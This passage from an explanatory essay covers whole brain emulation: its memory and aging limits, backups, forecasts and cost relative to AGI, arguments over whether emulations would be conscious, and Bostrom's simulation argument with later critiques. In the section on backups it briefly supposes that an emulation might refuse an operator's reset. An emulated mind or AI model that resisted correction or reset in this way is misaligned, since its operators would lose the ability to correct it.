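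It is unclear how much a brain can remember. The same memo estimates that describing all of a brain's synapses would take about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ bits. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a recording of a whole life would take under $2 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so a recording of a thousand years would take about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$, well below the synapse figure. But many of the bits in a brain specify its wiring, and memories share synapses, so new memories can disturb old ones long before the brain runs out of space. An old emulation would be more likely to forget its early life than to stop learning. Engineers could add synapses, but the model would then no longer be a copy of a human brain, and nobody knows how it would behave.

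An emulation need not age as a body does, because its builders could leave out disease and tissue wear. Hanson argues that it would still age, because complex systems become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. Within a few subjective centuries, he thinks, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. At $k = 1{,}000$, three subjective centuries take less than four months. He expects most emulations to be near their most productive age, which he puts at 50 or more.

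Hanson's argument relies on an analogy with other complex systems, not on measurements of minds. Older people tend to learn more slowly, but their brains have aged as well as gained experience, and the two effects are hard to separate. If tissue damage causes most of the slowing, an emulation without that damage might stay flexible for much longer than he expects.

A lone emulation at $k = 1{,}000$ would also be extremely isolated. If it sent a friend outside one message every subjective day, the friend would receive one every 86 seconds and could not keep up. Companions at the same speed would solve this, but that would require running several emulations instead of one. After a calendar year, such a group would have a thousand years of its own history and might no longer share a language or many values with the people outside.

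Backups could undo some of the damage. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. A spiking model requires 8,000 terabytes of memory, so keeping one copy for every year of a thousand-year run would take 8 million terabytes, which large data centres can already store.

However, restoring a backup also erases everything the emulation has learned since. If its operators reset it every subjective year, they would get a thousand separate years of work from the same starting point, connected only by notes. That might be enough for many projects, but not for one that depended on centuries of growing expertise. Hanson's emulations routinely make temporary copies, called spurs, that do a short task and then end. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from the task.

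Operators would also need to know which backup was healthy, and if the emulation had drifted gradually, there might be no obvious point where it went wrong. The emulation might also refuse the reset. Hanson expects emulations to think of ending a short-lived copy as forgetting rather than dying, but an emulation that had lived for 50 years since its last backup would lose much more than a copy that had existed for an afternoon.

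### When human emulation might arrive

In a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons gives the most specific recent forecast. He bases his dates for small brains on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in technology. His dates for mice and humans assume success with a brain of under a million neurons, and he calls them optimistic.

Neuroscientists in general expect emulation much later. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, including specialists in how the brain stores memories.

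| Forecast | Small brain | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | Fruit fly or young zebrafish in 3 to 8 years | 2030s, or 10 years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Median neuroscientist, 2025 | Worm around 2045 | Around 2065 | Around 2125 |

Part of the gap comes from what the forecasts assume. Schons assumes that early projects succeed and attract funding. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they would not preserve anyone's personality. The neuroscientists' median estimate was about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure could be enough for an emulation, so many of them doubted that the usual method would work at all.

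Schons's forecast of the late 2040s also depends on mapping becoming much cheaper. He puts the cost of the first human emulation at tens of billions of dollars, but in the same essay he estimates that a first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion at current equipment prices. Later writers sometimes make his forecast sound earlier than it is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* summarises expert opinion as "mid-2040s at the earliest", although the forecast it quotes is Schons's, which is for the late 2040s.

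### Emulation and advanced AI

Hanson assumed in 2016 that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability, so emulated workers would be in demand for a long period. Most forecasters now expect human-level AI to come first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which is still slightly earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

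AGI could speed up work on emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the shortest time it could take to achieve emulation after AGI arrives. Its author used a language model to help with many of the calculations and describes them as rough.

| Stage | Estimated time | Why it cannot go faster |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change | 3 to 12 months | Lab-grown neurons take 1 to 3 months to mature |
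| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Researchers must scan, emulate and check at least one brain |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The stages have to happen mostly in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author gives about 6 months as the most optimistic total and thinks more than 12 is realistic. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes working in parallel.

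Schons is more cautious, doubting that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling living or preserved tissue. Both use the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, but they disagree about how long the physical steps would take once thinking was no longer the bottleneck. The shorter schedule allows little time for failure. It also could not include a test of how an emulation changes over years, unless the emulation ran much faster than the memo's limit of five times human speed.

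The memo's author thinks emulations would have little effect on the arrival of advanced AI, even if they came within a year of it. An emulation would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of thought, which is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional at $200 an hour. The same 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Emulations would be worth the price only where the work needed a particular person, or human values that people trusted more than an AI's. The author doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy, because researchers can inspect and test AI models far more thoroughly than they could an emulated person.

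The main exception would be a worldwide halt to AI development that lasted long enough for emulations to catch up. The author gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that governments could agree on such a halt, for a combined chance of 1%. Both numbers are guesses, and a reader who thinks a halt is more likely could reasonably disagree about whether to fund the research now.

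Schons began studying emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI safer, but as AI has advanced, he has become less sure that it will. He now puts more weight on emulation as a scientific tool for studying mental illness and how brains work, which does not require it to arrive before AGI or run faster than a biological brain.

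## Would an emulation have a mind, and what follows for the simulation argument?

The simulation argument and any plan to survive as an emulation both fail unless simulated people can have experiences. Both rely on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1995 Chalmers defended this thesis with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. You behave as before, because the rest of your brain receives the signals it would have received anyway. They then replace a second neuron, and a third, until your whole brain is silicon.

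If the silicon brain has no experiences, yours must have disappeared along the way. If they vanished all at once, a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference between full consciousness and none. If they faded, at some stage you looked at a ripe tomato, experienced only a faint pink, and sincerely judged it to be bright red. You would have been reasoning normally but wrong about almost everything you were experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the experiences would stay.

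A second version considers whether silicon brains might have different experiences. Surgeons install a silicon copy of your visual cortex beside the original, with a switch between them. If the copy produced an experience of blue where the original produced red, flipping the switch would make a red tomato look blue to you, but you would not notice the change.

The philosopher John Searle rejects the link between behaviour and experience. He imagines a patient whose sight dims as chips replace parts of his brain, while he hears his own voice say that he sees perfectly well. But the patient's horrified thoughts would have to happen somewhere in his brain, and by assumption every part of it works as it did before.

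Implausible outcomes can still be real, as when some people with brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind, though their reasoning is usually impaired in other ways too, whereas Chalmers's patient reasons normally. The argument also requires chips that reproduce everything a neuron does to its neighbours. In the worm, that would include releasing neuropeptides as well as sending electrical signals. The argument therefore supports substrate independence only for models detailed enough to capture such effects. It also gives each neuron its own chip, whereas in today's simulations one processor handles millions of neurons in turn.

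### Searle's storm

Searle's best-known objection, from 1980, is that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think. He supports this with the Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The answers could convince a Chinese speaker that they came from someone who knows the language, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that following rules is not enough for understanding.

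*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) lists the usual replies to Searle's Chinese room argument. One is that the whole system understands Chinese, although the person in it does not. Another is that a robot with senses could connect the symbols to things in the world. The reply closest to emulation is that the program could reproduce the causal structure of a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle answered that a man could do the same with water pipes and valves, one for each synapse, and that neither he nor the plumbing would understand Chinese. His answer relies heavily on intuition. Someone who looked inside a skull without knowing what brains do might be just as sure that the tissue understood nothing.

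The storm comparison does not settle the matter either, because simulating some things reproduces them. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, and a simulated chess player can beat a real one. Searle thinks minds are more like storms than calculations, because he holds that the brain's biology causes consciousness in much the way the stomach causes digestion. He never identified which biological property does this. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) puts the burden of proof on critics, who should specify what a simulation lacks so that modellers can try to include it. This is a fair demand, but a simulation might lack a property that no program can supply.

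### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed such a property. His integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called $\Phi$, which measures roughly how far the causes and effects of a whole system go beyond those of its parts. To calculate it, one divides the system where the division makes the least difference and measures how much its causal structure changes. If the system can be split into independent parts without changing that structure, its $\Phi$ is zero.

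$\Phi$ depends on physical connections, whatever program is running. A transistor in an ordinary processor affects only a few others in each clock cycle, so the theory's supporters expect the chip to divide into many small pieces with very little $\Phi$ each. If they are right, an emulation on an ordinary computer could complain of pain exactly as the original person would without feeling anything. The same model might be conscious on neuromorphic hardware that had a separate circuit for each neuron, with the circuits connected as the neurons are in the brain.

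A version of Chalmers's thought experiment challenges this theory. Suppose surgeons replace a brain with physical chips, keeping all the connections, and then replace the chips, one group at a time, with an ordinary processor that simulates them. The person's behaviour never changes, but $\Phi$ falls. Supporters of the theory therefore have to accept that people could lose nearly all their experience without noticing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also showed in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing useful, would have a higher $\Phi$ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

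Most people would count that against the theory, but nobody has a better-tested alternative. If the theory is right, human emulations and simulated ancestors would both need special hardware to have experiences. Since we have experiences, we could not be living in a simulation on an ordinary computer.

### Whether the copy is you

Even a conscious emulation might be a new person who remembers your life. If someone runs two copies, they cannot both be the one person who was scanned. Some supporters of emulation think each copy immediately becomes a separate person, so that deleting it is a death, while others think a person survives as long as the memories do. Of the 22 biostasis practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed, 16 at least leaned towards seeing an ideal emulation as genuine revival, five leaned against, and one was unsure. Philosophers, who have less at stake, are more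 divided about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a copy elsewhere. Of them, 40.1% call it death and 35.2% call it survival. Asking the emulation would not help, because a faithful copy of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, as one practitioner pointed out.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom's 2003 paper calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has developed most of the technology that physics allows. An ancestor simulation is one that such a civilisation runs of its own history, with brains detailed enough to be conscious. He argues that at least one of the following is true:

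1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Let $f_p$ be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, $\bar N$ the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these runs, and $\bar H$ the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. The fraction of people who are simulated is then

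$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_p \bar N \bar H}{f_p \bar N \bar H + \bar H} = \frac{f_p \bar N}{f_p \bar N + 1}.$$

Suppose only 1% of civilisations become posthuman and only 1% of those run ancestor simulations, but each of these runs a million. Then $\bar N$ is 10,000, $f_p \bar N$ is 100, and 99% of all people are simulated. To bring the simulated share down to 1%, $f_p \bar N$ would have to be about 10,000 times smaller. This is why Bostrom thinks that if the third alternative is false, one of the first two must hold almost without exception.

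In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) themselves reported a flaw in the formula. $\bar H$ cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have about as many early inhabitants as those that don't. If a civilisation of a trillion people dies out, and another of a billion becomes posthuman and simulates its history ten times, the formula puts the simulated share of people at 83%. But only 10 billion of the 1,011 billion people, about 1%, are simulated.

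They offer two repairs. The first assumes that the difference in population is not astronomically large, for example no more than a factor of a million. If civilisations that run simulations have around 100 billion early inhabitants, as ours has had so far, the others would need to average over 100 million billion to break this assumption. That would take some 100 million years at a steady population of 20 billion. The second counts only people at a particular point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history has at most one such person, so its total population no longer matters.

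*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* claims that an attempt to write both repairs in formal logic revealed serious errors in them. It offers corrected versions but describes them as much less impressive, partly because the original depends on vague phrases such as "a significant number". The criticism mostly weakens the conclusion rather than eliminating it. If posthuman civilisations could each run billions of simulations, even a carefully worded version still leaves a striking choice between the argument's alternatives.

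### The computing needed for a history

Whether they could run so many depends on how much computing a conscious brain takes. Bostrom estimates $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. The higher figure comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. The lower is Moravec's estimate from the retina, which is a poor guide to emulation. Bostrom's own premise requires more detail. He assumes that a computer would produce experiences if it copied the brain's processes closely enough, for example at the level of individual synapses.

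He then assumes that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, with 30 million seconds in a year:

$$10^{11} \times 50 \times 3 \times 10^7 = 1.5 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds of human life}.$$

Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humanity would take $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations, but multiplying his figures gives $1.5 \times 10^{34}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{37}$, about 15 times as many. This makes little difference for a computer with the mass of a large planet, which he estimates could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. He says it could run the simulation with less than a millionth of its power for one second. At the top of his range, the correct figure is 15 millionths.

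The level of detail makes a far larger difference.

| Detail in each brain | Operations per second of brain time | Operations for all human lives | Time at $10^{42}$ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's lower estimate | $10^{14}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{34}$ | 15 nanoseconds |
| Bostrom's higher estimate | $10^{17}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{37}$ | 15 microseconds |
| Level 4 | $10^{18}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{38}$ | 0.15 milliseconds |
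| Level 5 | $10^{22}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{42}$ | 1.5 seconds |
| Level 6 | $10^{25}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{45}$ | 25 minutes |
| Level 10 | At least $10^{40}$ | At least $1.5 \times 10^{60}$ | At least 48 billion years |

(The last row assumes $10^{25}$ molecules in a brain, $10^{15}$ steps per simulated second, and only one operation per molecule at each step.)

The experiments on glia and neuropeptides suggest that modellers should move from level 4 to level 6, where simulating a history takes ten million times more computation. The planet-sized computer could still run about 21 billion such histories in a million years. At level 10, it could not have finished one even if it had been running since the universe began. The simulation argument therefore still works if emulations need a lot of biological detail, but not if experience depends on the movements of individual molecules.

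The planet-sized computer is hypothetical. El Capitan would take 2.7 trillion years to run one history at level 4. If each operation on the planet-sized machine erased a single bit at room temperature, then by Landauer's bound it would need at least $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ watts, about 17,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the argument doesn't need all of that capacity, since a machine a million times slower would finish a level 6 history in 48 years.

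### Why running speed hardly matters

The speed-up argument depends on how fast an emulation can run, but the simulation argument depends mainly on the total number of operations. If one second of brain time takes $c$ operations, running a brain $k$ times faster takes $kc$ operations per second, but for only $1/k$ of the time. For a life of length $T$, the total is

$$kc \times \frac{T}{k} = cT,$$

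whatever the value of $k$. The people inside could not tell how fast they were running, because their brains, clocks and surroundings would all speed up or slow down together. A history that ran a thousand times slower than life would add just as many people to $f_{\text{sim}}$.

The times in the table are averages over many histories run in parallel. To finish 100,000 years of human history in 1.5 seconds, a computer would have to run it about two trillion times faster than real time, far beyond the limit of about 500 times for a level 5 brain on 5 gigahertz processors. At that limit, each history would take 200 years, but the planet-sized computer could run about four billion others at the same time if it had enough memory. The limits that make a millionfold speed-up doubtful therefore barely affect the simulation argument.

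Other obstacles to emulation also matter less for ancestor simulations, which need no preserved brains or connectomes of particular people. They do need a good model of how brains grow and learn, because their inhabitants live whole lives, whereas an emulation of a scanned adult can start with a finished brain.

### Simulated minds and simulated universes

A simulated history would include more than brains, and some critics argue that simulating the rest would take too many resources. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza made this case in 2025, using the physical link between information and energy to estimate what it would take to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarser Earth that would still match observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found that even the least demanding version would need an astronomical amount of energy or power.

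Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that simulators only have to make the world look real to the people in it, not simulate a whole universe. They could invent details of distant stars and the insides of rocks only when someone looked, as video games do. If someone noticed an inconsistency, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back to a saved state. They could also read the simulated brains to prepare whatever a person was about to look at.

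Bostrom describes Vazza's estimate as one for a fully comprehensive simulation. That is not quite fair, given the coarser Earth, but his reply still works, because a simulator could invent the readings of a neutrino detector without simulating any neutrinos. The same reply applies to the claim that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and Bostrom adds that simulators might have quantum computers. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers a different objection, that undecidable problems in physics rule out a simulated universe. It argues that the objection works only if some physical process must solve such a problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has found one that does.

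All these objections concern simulated universes, not simulated minds. They do point to a gap in Bostrom's estimate, which counts only the operations needed to simulate brains. This is reasonable for ordinary sights and sounds, because simulating a body and its surroundings adds little to the computation a brain requires. But billions of people share their observations, and some use microscopes and particle accelerators. Bostrom assumes that superintelligent software would keep all these observations consistent, without estimating how much computation that would take.

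Vazza's calculation also assumes that the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours. If we are simulated, we may learn little about the world outside from our observations. Birch uses this possibility to argue that Bostrom's reasoning depends on an unjustified selective scepticism, in which people doubt that they have physical bodies but trust what they have learned, in the same world, about the limits of computers.

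Bostrom answers by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true and computers that can run simulations must exist. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument still works. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives holds. But this reasoning doesn't support a precise estimate of how many simulations there are, because if we are in one, we know almost nothing about the simulators' resources.

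### From a fraction to a belief

Suppose that 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. To conclude that you are 99% likely to be one of them, you need a further rule, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle:

$$\text{Cr}(\text{SIM} \mid f_{\text{sim}} = x) = x.$$

$\text{Cr}$ stands for credence, or degree of belief. Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If the only relevant thing you know is that 30% of people carry it, you should be 30% confident that you do. He also points out that if 99% of people were simulated and everyone guessed that they were, 99% would be right.

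The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, argues that this rule lacks support. He imagines a perfectly rational agent called Rat, who knows that more than 90% of human-like beings are simulated. She also knows that last night she stubbed her toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, which almost nobody else has experienced. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not. Nearly all simulated people are therefore sumans, so more than 85% of human-like beings are sumans.

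Rat does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman. If she applied indifference to both properties, she would be more than 90% confident that she was simulated and more than 85% confident that she was a suman. Since she can be both only if she did not have the experience, she would have to be at least 75% confident that last night never happened as she remembers it, which is absurd. Indifference cannot apply to every property a person is unsure about, and Weatherson finds no formal rule that allows it for "simulated" but not for "suman".

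The two differ in practice, however. Each person could define their own version of "suman" using an experience only they have had. If everyone then guessed they were sumans, nearly everyone would be wrong, because a person who has had the experience is a suman only if they are human. If everyone instead guessed they were simulated, nearly everyone would be right. The suman example shows that indifference needs restricting, but not that it fails where Bostrom uses it.

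Weatherson's other objection, that evidence may consist of more than experiences, is harder to answer. Someone who sees a dagger has evidence about a dagger, while a simulated person has at most evidence about a simulated one. If so, humans have evidence that they are human, even if their experiences feel the same as a simulated person's. A simulated person who relied on this argument would be just as confident, but wrong. Weatherson claims only that it is not irrational to be confident of being human even when most human-like beings are simulated, not that everyone must believe they are human.

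### How probable is it that we are simulated?

Even with the indifference principle, Bostrom's argument does not establish which of the three alternatives is true. He gives the third a "substantial probability" but no number. Popular versions are stated more confidently. Elon Musk, for example, has put the chance that we are in base reality, the one world that isn't simulated, at one in billions.

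The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects that such odds take it for granted that somebody runs the simulations. He compares two hypotheses, one on which nobody ever runs ancestor simulations and one on which they produce $N$ simulated realities. Each hypothesis guarantees that somebody exists to ask the question, so he does not count our existence as evidence for either. Starting with even odds, the probability that we are in base reality is

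$$\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{N+1} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(N+1)},$$

which is always more than a half. The probability that we are simulated approaches 50% as $N$ grows but never reaches it.

The one-half probability comes from Kipping's starting odds. Someone who began 90% confident that simulations get made would end up close to 90% confident of living in one. Kipping suggests that even odds are generous to the simulation hypothesis, because it is more complicated. His result is a good answer to Musk, but it hardly conflicts with Bostrom, whose view also leaves room for a world without simulations.

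A deeper disagreement is whether a hypothesis becomes more probable if it implies that more people have experiences like yours. Kipping assumes that it does not. The philosopher Teruji Thomas replaces Bostrom's claim that the ratio of simulated to non-simulated people is high with the claim that the expected ratio is high. If there is a 10% chance of a billion simulated people for every real one, and otherwise none, the ratio is probably zero but its expected value is 100 million. If your odds of being simulated should equal the expected ratio, then Kipping's even starting odds give $N/2$ to 1, a probability of

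$$\frac{N}{N+2},$$

which is almost certainty for large $N$. Reasoning of this kind has an awkward consequence. It would also make people almost certain of any theory that filled the universe with enough observers like them, before they had checked it against anything else.

Kipping and Thomas also disagree about what we should conclude if we start running ancestor simulations. Kipping argues that this would rule out the hypothesis that nobody runs them, and so make it very likely that we are simulated. Thomas denies that finding many simulations must raise the odds that we are simulated. Kipping's conclusion depends on simulated civilisations often running their own simulations. Bostrom's FAQ suggests they may not, because simulators could save computing power by stopping them first. If simulators always did so, only people in base reality would ever run ancestor simulations, and any civilisation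 that ran one could be sure it was not simulated.
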